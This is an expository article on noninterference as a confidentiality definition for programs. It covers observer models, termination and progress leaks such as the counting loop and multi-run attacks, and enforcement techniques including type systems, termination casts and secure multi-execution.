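# Noninterference and the observer: termination, timing and probabilistic leaks

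## Noninterference and the observer it assumes

Noninterference is a definition of confidentiality for computer systems. A program satisfies it when changing the program's secret data changes nothing that an outside party can see. Engineers use it to specify and prove the security of operating-system kernels, storage systems and ordinary applications. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer described the model in 1982, but Stephen Chong, in *Language-Based Security Lecture 2*, traces the idea to the "strong dependency" that Cohen introduced in 1976.

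Access control determines who may open a file, but it doesn't restrict what a program does with the contents afterwards. Noninterference covers the whole path from secret inputs to visible outputs. The observer is the outside party who sees those outputs, and the guarantee holds only for an observer with the powers that the definition grants. Chong describes much of the research of the last five decades as varying those powers, the kind of system, and the flows that a policy allows.

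### Two runs of one program

Give every variable in a program one of two labels: high for secret data, low for data the observer may see. Two starting states are low-equivalent if they agree on all low variables; their high variables may differ in any way. A program then satisfies noninterference under this condition:

> For any two low-equivalent starting states, if the program finishes from both, the two final states are also low-equivalent.

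The condition covers only runs that finish. For the moment, suppose that every run does.

Let `h` be a high variable and `l` a low one. The program `if h < 0 then h := -h` is secure, because it never touches `l`. The program `l := h` has an explicit leak: it copies the secret into view. An implicit leak takes a less obvious route, as in

`if h < 0 then l := 42`

Suppose the program runs twice from `l = 0`, once with `h = -1` and once with `h = 5`. The first run ends with `l = 42` and the second with `l = 0`, so low-equivalent starting states have produced different low results. The second run never assigns to `l`, but the observer still learns that `h` is not negative.

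That is why examining runs one at a time cannot show whether a program satisfies noninterference. A counterexample always consists of two runs, and the run with `h = 5` looks wrong only when compared with the run that had a negative secret. Computer scientists use the term hyperproperty for a requirement like this, which constrains sets of runs together.

### Blocking both leaks with types

Dorothy and Peter Denning published a method for certifying programs against such leaks in 1977, and Volpano, Smith and Irvine recast it as a type system in 1996. The checker reads the program text without running it and keeps an extra label, usually written pc (for "program counter"), that records the secrecy of the decisions that led to the current line.

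An expression is high if any variable in it is high, and a constant is low. The checker allows an assignment `x := e` only if information may flow from the higher of pc and the label of `e` to the label of `x`. So a low variable can receive a value only when both the value and the context are low. At a branch or loop, the checker raises pc to include the label of the condition, checks the body under the raised pc, and then restores the old pc.

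Under this rule, `l := h + 42` fails because the expression is high and the target is low. The assignment in `if h < 0 then l := 42` also fails because the condition raises pc to high, even though the constant is not secret. The secure program `if h < 0 then h := -h` passes because a high target may receive anything. The same rule works with more than two labels if any two have a least upper bound, the lowest label that is at least as secret as both. Denning argued for this requirement because data computed from two sources needs a definite label.

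Acceptance by the type checker is evidence that a program is secure, but the checker may also reject secure programs because its rules are imprecise. For example, it rejects `l := h; l := 0` at the first assignment, even though the program satisfies the two-run definition because the final value of `l` is always zero. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004) describes such type systems as inherently imprecise, rejecting many secure programs even in simple languages.

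But whether `l := h; l := 0` is secure also depends on what the observer can see. The program is secure against someone who reads `l` only at the end, but someone who can read `l` between the two assignments learns the value of `h`, so the checker was right to reject the program for that observer.

### What the observer can work out

There is a second way to state the definition, which starts from what the observer knows. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2023), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, treat a program as a function f and define the knowledge set for an input a as

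K(a) = { a′ : f(a′) = f(a) }

These are the inputs that an observer who knows f cannot rule out after seeing the result. A smaller set means more knowledge, and the authors remark that "uncertainty" would be the more accurate name. This works only if the observer knows the program. Chong points out that noninterference usually makes this assumption implicitly.

When a program has low inputs, the observer starts with every initial state that is low-equivalent to the real one. After the run, the observer keeps only the states that would have led to the same low result. Suppose `h` is one of 0, 1, 2, 3 and `l` starts at 0. Running `l := h mod 2` with `h = 3` ends with `l = 1`, which shrinks the set of possible secrets from {0, 1, 2, 3} to {1, 3}. After `l := l + 1`, all four values remain possible.

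A program satisfies the two-run definition of noninterference exactly when no run shrinks the observer's knowledge set. For example, `l := h mod 2` violates the two-run definition because the starts `h = 2` and `h = 3` are low-equivalent but end in different low values. If a run shrinks the knowledge set, some state has dropped out because it leads to a different low result, and that state and the real one form a violating pair. Conversely, each state in a violating pair is missing from the knowledge set for a run from the other. The knowledge set also shows what leaked. The set {1, 3} contains exactly the odd secrets, so the observer has learned the parity and nothing else.

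### The observer as a function

Both formulations so far define the observer's view as the final values of the low variables. Chong instead makes it a parameter, a function (here called view) from the history of a run to what the observer sees of it. Noninterference then requires that any two runs from low-equivalent starts have equal views. The view could be the state of a few compromised machines in a distributed system, or a trace of the power the system consumes. The program `l := h; l := 0` is secure if the view returns the last value of `l`, but insecure if it returns every value `l` takes.

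A view v is at least as rich as a view w if w can be computed from v, that is, if there is a function p with w(r) = p(v(r)) for every run r. Noninterference for v then implies noninterference for w, because if v(r₁) = v(r₂), then w(r₁) = p(v(r₁)) = p(v(r₂)) = w(r₂). Hunt and colleagues prove that w can be computed from v exactly when every knowledge set under v is contained in the corresponding set under w, so knowledge sets give the same ordering of views.

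A proof of security against one view also covers any view that reveals only part of the same information. It covers no others, and in many pairs of views, each reveals something the other does not. Hunt and colleagues illustrate this with the colours red, orange, green and blue. One function reports whether a colour is primary (red or blue), and another reports whether it appears on a traffic light (all but blue). Neither answer determines the other. Observers therefore cannot in general be ranked from weak to strong on a single scale, and "secure against a weak observer" means little until someone specifies the view.

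### Abstract non-interference

Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2004) built a theory on this parameter in *Abstract Non-Interference*. They model the observer as an abstraction, a term from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by computing with properties of data instead of the data itself. For instance, a parity analysis can determine that an even number plus an odd number is odd without using the value of either number. An abstraction ρ maps each value to the set that represents its property, so the parity abstraction maps 3 to the set of odd numbers. An observer modelled by ρ cannot distinguish two values that ρ maps to the same set.

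In the simplest version, which the literature calls narrow, a program f is secure if

φ(x₁) = φ(x₂) implies ρ(f(x₁)) = ρ(f(x₂)) for all inputs x₁ and x₂.

Here φ is what the two inputs must share, and ρ is what the observer sees of the result. If φ keeps the exact low inputs and discards the high ones, and ρ shows the exact low outputs, the definition reduces to the ordinary two-run definition.

Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2009), in *A proof system for Abstract Non-Interference*, give an example in which the secret serves as a loop counter:

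`while h > 0 do l := l + 2; h := h - 1`

If `l` starts at 1, secrets 0, 1, 2 and 3 lead to final values 1, 3, 5 and 7, so an observer who sees the number can work out the secret. An observer who sees only whether `l` is odd or even learns nothing, because adding 2 never changes parity. Sign also has only two possible values here, but an observer who sees it can learn something about the secret. If `l` starts at -1, secret 0 leaves it negative, while secret 3 raises it to 5.

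*The PER Model of Abstract Non-Interference* (Hunt and Mastroeni, 2005) gives a direct construction of the most precise observer to whom a program leaks nothing. For each low input, the construction groups all the low outputs that can arise as the secret varies into one class, because the observer must not be able to distinguish them. It then merges classes that overlap.

For the loop, the input `l = 1` puts 1, 3, 5 and all later odd numbers in one class. The input `l = -1` adds −1 to that class, and lower odd inputs add the remaining odd numbers. The even numbers form the other class. The most precise harmless observer therefore sees only parity. An observer who can distinguish some pair of odd numbers will see a difference for some low input and some pair of secrets. For `l := |l| * Sign(h)`, with Sign returning 1 or −1, the construction merges each number with its negative, so the most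 precise harmless observer sees the absolute value.

Such an observer always exists for a deterministic program, because harmless observers stay harmless when they pool what they see. If neither of two views changes between two runs, the pair does not change either. This reasoning fails when programs make random choices. If one observer sees a random bit and another sees the exclusive-or of that bit and a secret bit, each alone sees a fair coin toss, but together they can recover the secret.

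The narrow definition can raise false alarms, which Hunt and Mastroeni call deceptive flows. For example, suppose `h` is never zero and an observer sees the parity of `l` before `l := l * h * h` runs and the sign of `l` afterwards. The final sign is the same as the original sign, so it carries no information about `h`. But the starting values `l = 2` and `l = -2` have the same parity and end with different signs, which the narrow definition counts as a violation. The full version of abstract non-interference avoids this by running the program on the whole class of inputs that look alike to the observer and comparing the properties of the resulting sets. For every `h`, the even numbers produce results of both signs, so the full version reports no violation.

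The full version, even in its 2004 form, also has a parameter for the property of the secret that the observer must not learn. In *Abstract Non-Interference*, Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2018) likewise let a policy specify both which private information to protect and what the observer sees. In *Abstract Interpretation-based Verification for Confidentiality*, Mastroeni and Pasqua (2026) separate the property of the input to protect, the inputs to compare, and the observer's view of the output. Their example program computes the remainder of an integer divided by 2, and the observer sees the exact result. The policy protects the sign of the input and compares only inputs of equal parity. The program satisfies this policy because inputs of equal parity give the same remainder. For example, −4 and 0 both give 0, and −3 and 5 both give 1. The program reveals parity, which the policy permits, but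 not the sign.

They also compare the theory with a weaker requirement called opacity, under which an observer must never become certain that a given fact is true. In an example they take from Schoepe and Sabelfeld, a program reports a user's location, except when the user is in a clinic, when it reports the fixed point (100, 200). That point lies outside the clinic and the user might really be there, so an observer who sees it cannot be certain that the user is in the clinic. An observer who sees any other point knows that the user is outside the clinic. Opacity of "the user is in the clinic" requires only that the knowledge set keep at least one location outside the clinic, whereas noninterference requires that it keep every possible location. Opacity is weak protection here because an observer who sees (100, 200) can still infer that the user is probably in the clinic.

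The harmless observer describes what an observer can safely see, but real observers might see more. The parity result for the loop is therefore useful only if something in the surrounding system keeps people from reading the number itself.

### Powers beyond a fixed view

*Expressing Information Flow Properties* (Kozyri, Chong and Myers, 2022) sorts security conditions by what the adversary can do. In several of them, the adversary can do more than observe a result. It may supply inputs while the system runs, choose each input based on earlier outputs, run as a program alongside the victim, or write part of the code.

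An observer's memory matters once a program produces more than one output. An observer who remembers only the latest output has less information than one who remembers them all, so by the ordering above it should be easier to guard against, but this does not hold for some policies that change over time.

The two-run definition's guarantee holds even against an observer with unlimited computing power, because no amount of calculation can distinguish identical observations. But a program that outputs an encrypted secret violates the definition even if nobody could break the cipher in practice, because the ciphertext varies with the message and the key. To accept such a program, a definition has to limit what the observer can compute.

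An observer can also notice a program's running time, power consumption and heat, which all vary with what the program is doing. A view of final values omits these, and it omits even whether the program finishes. The program `while h > 0 do skip` runs forever when `h` is positive and stops at once otherwise. It satisfies the two-run definition because no two finished runs disagree on any low variable, but anyone who notices that it has hung knows that `h` is positive.

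## What leaks when non-termination is ignored

The two-run definition that compares only finished runs is called batch-job termination-insensitive noninterference. A batch job takes all its inputs at the start, has no contact with the outside while it runs, and leaves its results in memory. Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved that their 1996 type system enforces this form of noninterference. *Information-Flow-Control Type Systems*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, also assumes an observer who sees only the final values of public variables.

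The condition holds for any pair of runs in which at least one hangs, so a hung run counts as matching every other run. Suppose one run ends with `l = 0`, another ends with `l = 1`, and a third hangs. The hung run matches both finished runs, although they do not match each other. Sterling and Harper (2022), in *Sheaf semantics of termination-insensitive noninterference*, object that this relation cannot model real indistinguishability, which is transitive: if A looks like B and B looks like C, then A looks like C.

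The usual defence of ignoring non-termination is that a hang reveals very little. A program such as `while h > 0 do skip` either hangs or finishes, so a run reveals at most one bit. The 1999 paper on JFlow, which became Jif, applied the same reasoning to programs that run out of memory. The error ends the program, so it can reveal only one bit per execution.

This reasoning is correct for a program that runs once and shows nothing until it finishes, but it fails for programs that print as they run.

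### The counting loop

The program `output h; while true do skip` prints its secret and then hangs. No run finishes, so the batch-job definition has nothing to compare and counts the program as secure. A type checker still catches this leak, because `output h` sends a high value to a low channel. In 2008 Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, gave a program that gets past the checker as well:

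```
for i = 0 to max do
    output i;
    if i = h then (while true do skip)
```

Here `max` is the largest value the secret can take. If `h = 3`, the observer sees 0, 1, 2, 3 and then nothing more, so the last number printed is the secret.

A checker in the tradition of Denning and Denning treats an output like an assignment to a low variable, so it requires both the printed value and the pc label to be low.

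1. The loop condition compares `i` with `max`. Both are low, so pc stays low inside the loop.
2. `output i` prints a low value under a low pc, which the rule allows.
3. The test `i = h` contains a high variable, so the checker raises pc to high for the branch.
4. The branch contains only `while true do skip`, which prints nothing and assigns to no low variable, so the high pc rules nothing out.
5. After the branch, the checker restores pc to low, and `output i` is therefore legal in the next round too.

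The mistake is in step 5. Restoring pc is safe if the program always gets past the branch, because reaching the next line then reveals nothing about the test. In the counting loop, the program gets past the branch only when `i` differs from the secret `h`, so each new number rules out one more possible value of `h`.

Whether the checker accepts a program depends on how the programmer writes the loop. For every secret, the program `for i = 0 to h do output i; while true do skip` prints the same numbers as the accepted program, but the checker rejects it because the output is inside a loop whose bound is secret. Askarov and colleagues wrote versions of the accepted program for Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Ada, which check information flow in Java, Caml and Ada programs.

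A crash leaks information just as a hang does. The FlowCaml version replaces the infinite loop with a recursion that overflows the stack. The paper concludes that this channel is not just a special case of a timing leak.

### A definition for programs with output

To describe what the checkers do guarantee, Askarov and colleagues follow the observer's knowledge set through a run. Fix the low inputs, and let K(o) be the set of secrets for which the program's outputs begin with the sequence o. Each further output can only shrink this set. Termination-sensitive noninterference requires that it never shrink: K(o·v) = K(o) whenever v can follow o. The termination-insensitive version requires only that

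K(o·v) = ⋃ K(o·v′), where the union runs over every possible next output v′.

The union contains every secret for which the program prints something after o. The observer may therefore learn from the fact that another output appeared, but must learn nothing more from its value.

Suppose `h` lies between 0 and 7 and the counting loop has printed 0, 1, 2. The knowledge set is {2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7}. When 3 appears, the observer can rule out 2, so the program violates the termination-sensitive definition. But 3 is the only number that could have come next, so the union over possible next outputs is also {3, 4, 5, 6, 7}, and the program satisfies the termination-insensitive definition. The program `output h; while true do skip` violates both. If it prints 5, the knowledge set shrinks to {5}, while knowing only that it printed something leaves all eight secrets possible.

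Cecchetti's *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* states the same requirement for any two runs with equivalent low inputs. However far each run has got, the visible events of one must be a prefix of the visible events of the other. One run may stop printing early, but the two may never print different values at the same position. For a program that prints once, just before it finishes, this reduces to the batch-job definition.

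Askarov and colleagues prove that every program their Denning-style type system accepts satisfies the new definition. Later work often calls this definition progress-insensitive noninterference, as Bay and Askarov (2020) do in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*.

Even carefully verified systems may guarantee only termination-insensitive security. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins and colleagues, 2016) proves termination-insensitive noninterference for a simplified model of SAFE, a computer design whose hardware attaches a label to every word of data. A proof assistant checked every step of the proof. In the model, the whole machine halts when an instruction might violate the policy. Secret data can influence whether it halts, and the theorem does not limit what an observer learns from the halt.

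### The knowledge tree

The counting loop leaks the whole secret, but only after a great many outputs. Askarov and colleagues prove that no program satisfying their definition can do substantially better. Their proof arranges everything the observer might see in a tree. Each node is labelled with the observer's knowledge set, which at the root, before the observer has seen anything, is the set of all secrets. A node's children are the events that can come next, either a particular output or a hang. The proof assumes the worst case, an observer who recognises a hang with certainty.

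If a program prints the secret's bits one by one, every node in its tree has two output children, one for 0 and one for 1. After two outputs the tree has four leaves, each with a quarter of the secrets, and after N outputs it has 2^N leaves.

A program that satisfies the termination-insensitive definition cannot branch like this. Suppose a node had two output children, v and w. The definition makes both of their knowledge sets equal to the same union, so the sets equal each other. But the program is deterministic, so each secret leads to only one next event and cannot belong to both sets. Some secret leads to each output, so neither set is empty, and two non-empty sets with no common member cannot be equal. Every node therefore has at most one output child and possibly a hang, so the tree is a single line of outputs with at most one dead end at each step.

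An observer who watches for up to t outputs can see the program hang after any number of outputs from 0 to t − 1, or can see all t. There are therefore at most t + 1 possible observations, and both limits follow from this count.

The first limit applies to programs that leak reliably, meaning that a single run identifies the secret whatever its value. An N-bit secret requires a separate leaf for each of its 2^N possible values, so t must be at least 2^N − 1. This grows faster than any polynomial in N, so no program that satisfies the definition leaks reliably in polynomial time. The counting loop needs 2^N outputs because it prints each number before testing it. Testing each number first reduces this to 2^N − 1, the minimum.

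An observer who has not narrowed the candidates to one can still guess. Let p(s) be the probability of secret s, and suppose the observer guesses g at a leaf with knowledge set K. The run ends at that leaf with probability p(K), and the guess is then right with probability p(g)/p(K). The product is p(g), so the overall chance of success is the sum of p(g) over all leaves. If all N-bit secrets are equally likely, each term is 1/2^N, and

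probability of a correct guess ≤ (t + 1)/2^N.

A blind guess at an N-bit secret succeeds with probability 1/2^N, and watching the program produce t outputs adds at most t/2^N. This gain is negligible when t is polynomial in N. A million outputs give the observer at most about one chance in 4,300 of guessing a 32-bit secret, and about one in 3 × 10^32 for a 128-bit secret.

The bound applies to guessing the entire secret, but parts of the secret can leak much faster. A program that hangs if the top bit of `h` is 1 and otherwise prints 0 reveals that bit with at most one output. A program that produces up to t outputs has t + 1 distinguishable outcomes, so it can reveal n chosen bits with at most 2^n − 1 outputs. Ten bits of a 128-bit key therefore need at most 1,023 outputs. The other 118 bits still make the full key infeasible to guess, but that doesn't help if the observer wanted only those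 ten.

### How fast the loop leaks in practice

Askarov and colleagues measured the leak with a modified version of their FlowCaml program. Printing is slow, so they replaced the print call with a function that had the same security labels but only stored the latest number in shared memory. A separate process checked the number at intervals and treated the program as hung once the number stopped changing.

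On a 3 GHz processor, this setup revealed a 32-bit secret in under 6 seconds. Each additional bit doubles the time. The researchers estimated about 18 1/2 days for a credit card number, which they count as 15 significant digits or 50 bits. They considered encryption keys of 128 bits or more out of reach. At the measured rate, a 128-bit key would take on the order of 10^22 years.

The setup favoured the attacker, because shared memory is fast and the processor can compare a 32-bit integer in one step. A real output channel would probably be slower and a modern machine would be faster, but these differences matter far less than the size of the secret. A thousandfold speedup would cut the time to leak the card number to about 27 minutes, but leaking the key would still take around 10^19 years.

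### Small and predictable secrets

A programmer can often choose a longer encryption key, but many secrets have a fixed size. Demange and Sands, in *All Secrets Great and Small*, give the examples of a card's security code and a field in a patient record that shows whether the patient has HIV. A three-digit code has 1,000 possible values, so the counting loop reveals it within 1,000 outputs. The patient field has two values, so a program that hangs on one of them reveals the field in a single run. The theorems still hold, but they give no protection. With N = 1 and t = 1, the limit on the probability of a correct guess is 2/2, or certainty.

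Large secrets have the same problem when some values are much more likely than others. Different leaves have disjoint knowledge sets, so the observer makes a different guess at each one. The observer's chance of guessing the secret is therefore at most the sum of the t + 1 largest probabilities, and a program can reach this limit by testing candidates in order from most to least likely.

Suppose a 128-bit field always holds one of four known values, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Guessing the most likely value succeeds half the time. Now suppose a program compares the field with the first three values in order, hanging on a match and printing 0 after each mismatch. A hang after zero, one or two outputs identifies one of the three values tested, and three outputs identify the remaining one. The observer therefore always learns the secret from at most three outputs, although the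 field is as long as an encryption key. A password that many people use is weak for the same reason.

Demange and Sands therefore propose labelling big and small secrets separately and banning termination leaks only for small ones. Data labelled as a big secret must not depend on a small one, because copying the HIV field into a 128-bit variable would not make its value harder to guess.

### More than one run

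These limits all assume that the observer sees the program run once. In *Multi-run security*, Birgisson and Sabelfeld examine what happens when an attacker can run a batch job repeatedly with different low inputs while the secret stays the same. Anyone who can send requests to a web server or insert a smartcard into a reader may be in this position.

Their example is `while h & l do skip`, where `&` combines two numbers bit by bit. If `l` has a single 1 in its binary form, the program hangs exactly when `h` has a 1 in the same place. The program prints nothing and never changes `l`, so it satisfies the batch-job definition, and each run reveals just one bit. Suppose `h` is a four-bit secret with the value 11, which is 1011 in binary. The attacker runs the program four times:

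| `l` | Result | Secrets still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hangs | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 |
| 2 | hangs | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| 4 | finishes | 3, 11 |
| 8 | hangs | 11 |

Each run halves the number of candidates, so an N-bit secret takes N runs. This differs from the counting loop because more outputs within one run only add leaves to the knowledge tree, while another run with a new input multiplies them. If each run has at most t + 1 outcomes, then r runs have at most (t + 1)^r, and the limit on the probability of guessing a uniform secret rises to (t + 1)^r/2^N. A batch job has two outcomes, finishing or hanging, so N runs raise this limit to 1.

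Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried the attack on a program that Jif had certified. The program took a bit position as input and looped forever if the secret had a 1 at that position. A short Python script ran it once for each of the 32 positions and recorded a 1 whenever it had not finished after one second. The attack revealed about one bit per second. The researchers point out that this is fast enough to leak a credit card number within a minute, while the counting loop would take 18 1/2 days. At the same rate, leaking a 128-bit key would take about two minutes.

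Repeated runs tell the attacker more only if the attacker can change the low input. Every run of `while h do skip` reveals only whether `h` is zero. Birgisson and Sabelfeld model this by intersecting the knowledge sets from all possible low inputs, which gives everything the attacker could learn from any number of runs. For an 8-bit secret, the intersection for `while h do skip` is either {0} or {1, …, 255}, so the total leak is one bit. For `while h = l do skip`, the attacker can try every value of `l` until the program hangs, and the intersection always contains the secret alone. There are 256 possible intersections, so the total leak is eight bits.

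They also give a type system that limits the total leak to one bit over any number of runs. It labels data by whether it is secret and whether the attacker can influence it, and it rejects any loop that depends on both secret and attacker-controlled data. The guarantee covers batch jobs whose secret does not change between runs. They expect that extending it to interactive programs would be difficult, because any visible event after a loop on secret data reveals that the loop ended.

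A program with several threads can have the same effect in a single run by using one thread for each bit of the secret. Each thread hangs if its bit is 1 and otherwise prints the bit's position. An observer can then read the printed positions as 0s and the missing ones as 1s. The 2008 limits assume a deterministic program, so they do not apply here, where the order of the outputs depends on how the threads take turns.

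Some systems automatically restart programs that hang, so an attacker doesn't have to rerun them by hand. Cecchetti observes that this makes the leak easy to exploit. Bay and Askarov describe a consensus among researchers that progress-insensitive noninterference is suitable for trusted code, where the aim is to prevent accidents, but that untrusted code needs a stronger definition.

Many applications contain both kinds of code. Cecchetti's example is a phone app that combines the user's precise location with map-drawing code from an outside supplier. The location request may hang where the signal is poor, which reveals a little about the user's location. The supplier might also have written its code to hang at particular locations. The termination-insensitive definition permits both leaks, although the app's developer might reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

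## Enforcing termination-sensitive noninterference

To enforce termination-sensitive noninterference, a tool has to determine whether secrets can affect whether a program keeps going. No algorithm can do this for every program. Let P be any piece of code that takes no input and prints nothing, and consider

`(if h = 1 then P); output 1`

If P halts, the program prints 1 whatever the secret `h` is. If P runs forever, the program prints 1 only when `h` is not 1. The program is therefore secure exactly when P halts. No tool can classify every such program correctly, because it would then solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. A sound tool (one that never lets an insecure program leak) has to reject some secure programs, require evidence that loops finish, or change how programs run.

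### Banning loops on secrets

The type system in *Eliminating covert flows with minimum typings* (Volpano and Smith, 1997) rejects a program if any construct that might not terminate has a label above the lowest. A loop therefore needs both a low condition and a low pc label. A low condition alone is not enough, because `if h < 0 then (while true do skip)` loops on a constant but hangs only when the secret `h` is negative. Similarly, the program must evaluate operations that can fail, such as division, which fails when the divisor is zero, inside a `try` command that has the lowest label.

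This rule rejects the counting loop, but it also rejects `while h > 0 do h := h - 1`, which always finishes. In *Precise Enforcement of Progress-Sensitive Security*, Moore, Askarov and Chong (2012) object that such bans exclude many useful and secure programs.

Their own type system is more permissive. It gives each command a termination label, an upper bound on what an observer can learn from the command finishing. A loop's termination label includes the labels of its condition, its context and anything in its body that might hang. The checker adds each command's termination label to the pc label of the command that follows it. A program may then loop on a secret as long as it does nothing visible afterwards.

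This corrects the mistake that makes a Denning-style checker accept the counting loop, because pc no longer drops back after a branch that might hang. The loop body repeats, so the checker applies the raised pc to the whole body and rejects `output i`.

Moore and colleagues assume an observer who can tell that no more output will come, but not whether the program finished or hung. They can therefore accept `output 1; while h > 0 do skip`, which Volpano and Smith's rule rejects. But someone who sees the command prompt return after running that program would learn that `h` is not positive.

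### Non-termination as an effect

In programming-language theory, an effect is anything a computation does besides returning a value, such as writing to memory or throwing an exception. Hirsch and Cecchetti (2020), in *Giving Semantics to Program-Counter Labels via Secure Effects*, treat possible non-termination as an effect and give it a label, here called N. In their language, a program can run forever only by using a recursion operator. The type checker allows that operator only where information may flow from the pc label to N.

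If N is the lowest label, the result is classic termination-sensitive noninterference. If N is the highest, recursion is allowed everywhere and only the termination-insensitive guarantee remains. If N is in between, the guarantee depends on the observer. Suppose the labels are public, staff and secret, in rising order, and N is staff. Code may recurse after branching on staff data, but code that has branched on secret data may not, so it always finishes. Staff who notice a hung job therefore learn nothing secret from it.

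The definition assumes that public observers don't notice hangs. If a customer notices that a report never arrives, the hang may reveal staff data, but not secret data. Choosing N therefore means assuming who can see a job fail, and the type checker cannot test that assumption. The rule restricts programs as much as a ban on secret loops does, but only for data above N.

Hirsch and Cecchetti prove termination-sensitive noninterference by translating programs into a language where a result's type records that the computation might not terminate. For that language they need only the termination-insensitive theorem, which is generally easier to prove. The termination-sensitive theorem for the original language then follows.

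### Calling a termination prover

Some loops on secrets are safe only for certain public values. Moore and colleagues give this example, in which `stride` is low:

```
output 0;
while h > 0 do h := h - stride;
output 1
```

If `stride` is positive, the loop finishes for every secret, so the final 1 reveals nothing. Otherwise the loop finishes only if `h` starts at zero or below. A static checker cannot accept this program, because the value of `stride` isn't known until the program runs.

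In their system, the programmer marks such a loop with a `cast`. At the cast, the system runs a termination analysis, which may use the program text, the low variables and the low outputs so far, but no secrets. The analysis either shows that the loop finishes for every secret, shows that it hangs for every secret, or is inconclusive. If it is inconclusive, the system stops the program. Stopping reveals nothing about the secret, because the analysis used only low data and would have given the same result for any other secret.

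That argument requires every low-equivalent run to reach the cast. Suppose a cast is inside a branch that runs only when `h > 0`, and the analysis cannot determine whether the loop in that branch finishes. The system then stops the program only for positive `h`, which leaks whether `h` is positive. The type system therefore forbids casts under a high pc, and the programmer has to put the whole `if` inside the cast.

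With a cast around its test, the counting loop prints 0 and then stops for every secret, because low data is not enough to determine whether `i = h`. The system can also stop secure runs. If `stride` is 0, it stops the earlier example even when `h` is 0 and the loop would have ended immediately.

The prototype searches for a linear expression that has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed amount in each iteration. In the example, `h` is such an expression when `stride` is positive. Analysing two nested loops took 31 calls to the Z3 solver and under 0.8 seconds on a 2.4 GHz machine. If a loop always finishes, a compiler could do this analysis in advance.

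Because stopping a program is drastic, Moore and colleagues also let it continue within a budget B. After an inconclusive cast, the next low output uses one unit, and the system blocks any output that would exceed the budget. The observer can distinguish at most B + 1 outcomes through progress, which is log₂(B + 1) bits. With a budget of 3, the counting loop prints at most 0, 1, 2 and 3. The observer can identify the secrets 0, 1 and 2, but all larger ones look the same, so there are four outcomes and at most two bits. A budget of zero gives progress-sensitive security, and an infinite budget gives progress-insensitive security. Even a budget of 1 allows one bit, which can fully reveal a secret with only two values.

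To see how often real programs would need such enforcement, Moore and colleagues modified the Jif compiler to find loops that could leak information through progress, then inspected those loops by hand.

| Code | Loops | Needed a cast | Simple arithmetic proves termination | Needs reasoning about data structures | Bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jif standard library | 75 | 66 | 28 | 35 | 3 |
| Civitas, a remote voting system | 310 | 89 | 88 | 1 | 0 |

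The three bugs were loops that never advanced to the next element, so they hung on any non-empty collection. Every other loop always finishes. This is good evidence that carefully written code rarely leaks through progress. However, it comes from only one application and its library, and the modified compiler did not check for leaks that cross from one method to another.

### Running one copy per label

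*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running a program once for each security label. With two labels, the low copy receives the real low inputs and a default value, such as 0, in place of each secret. The high copy receives all the real inputs. The system releases low outputs only from the low copy and high outputs only from the high copy. Low outputs cannot depend on the secrets, because the low copy never receives them.

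Suppose the counting loop runs this way with `h = 3`. The low copy has `h = 0`, so it prints 0 and hangs. The high copy counts to 3 and hangs too, but the system discards its low outputs. The observer sees a single 0 whatever the secret is, provided that the low copy doesn't have to wait for the high one. This requires no analysis of the loop and no access to its source code.

The programmer gets no warning that the output has changed. If the program was secure, its low outputs did not depend on the secret, so the default value should produce the right ones. Researchers call an enforcement mechanism transparent if it leaves the behaviour of secure programs unchanged.

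Moore and colleagues considered the overhead high and doubted that the technique would work for policies that permit some release of secrets. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, later developed a version that supports declassification.

Splitting a program into isolated tasks avoids running the same code twice. *IFC Inside* (Heule, Stefan and colleagues, 2015) gives each task one label and lets tasks communicate only through labelled messages. If a task gets stuck, the scheduler removes it and the others continue, so a secret task cannot send a signal by freezing the whole system. But a public task can read a secret task's answer only after raising its own label, and it can then no longer write to public destinations.

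### The limits of transparency

Algehed and Flanagan (2020), in *Transparent IFC Enforcement*, asked which guarantees a transparent mechanism can provide. They model a batch job that takes a set of labelled items and either returns all its results together or never finishes. Every secure program must satisfy the two-run definition for finished runs, and they combine this with one of four termination criteria, listed here from strictest to loosest:

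| Criterion | What it requires | A program that meets no stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The program always finishes. | Returns its input |
| Termination-sensitive | On low-equivalent inputs, it finishes on all or on none. | Hangs unless a certain public item is present |
| Monotonically terminating | If it finishes on an input, it still finishes after someone removes the items an observer may not see. | Hangs if a certain secret item is present |
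| Termination-insensitive | Nothing | Hangs if a certain secret item is absent |

In this model, secure multi-execution guarantees only monotonic termination. When it runs the program that hangs if a secret item is present, the low copy finishes but the high copy hangs. The combined result never arrives, so an observer waiting for it learns that the item is there. An observer who receives the low copy's output as soon as it is ready learns nothing about the item. The strength of multi-execution therefore depends on whether the observer can see the whole job end.

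Multi-execution is also transparent only for monotonically terminating programs. It breaks the program that hangs when a secret item is absent, because the low copy never has that item.

Algehed and Flanagan report a proof by Ngo and colleagues that no mechanism can make every program satisfy termination-sensitive noninterference without changing the behavior of some programs that already satisfy it. The proof still holds if the mechanism only has to preserve the behavior of secure programs that always terminate.

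A diagonal argument shows why. Suppose such a mechanism exists, and apply it to programs that take a secret number and return a secret number. All secrets look alike to a public observer, so each modified program must halt on every secret or on none. We can therefore list the modified programs that always halt by running them all side by side on one secret and recording those that halt. Because the mechanism preserves the results of programs that always halt, every function such a program can compute is computed by some program on the list. Now consider a program that takes a number k, runs the k-th program on the list with input k, and adds 1 to the result. It always halts, so some program on the list must compute the same function. But for every k, its result on input k differs from that of the k-th program, which is a contradiction.

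Full transparency is possible for the termination-insensitive guarantee, but very slow. Algehed and Flanagan's mechanism first checks that the program finishes on the real input. Then, for each label, it runs the program on all inputs that look like the real one to an observer at that label, interleaving the runs, and takes the output of whichever run finishes first. The search always ends because the real input, on which the program is known to finish, is among the candidates.

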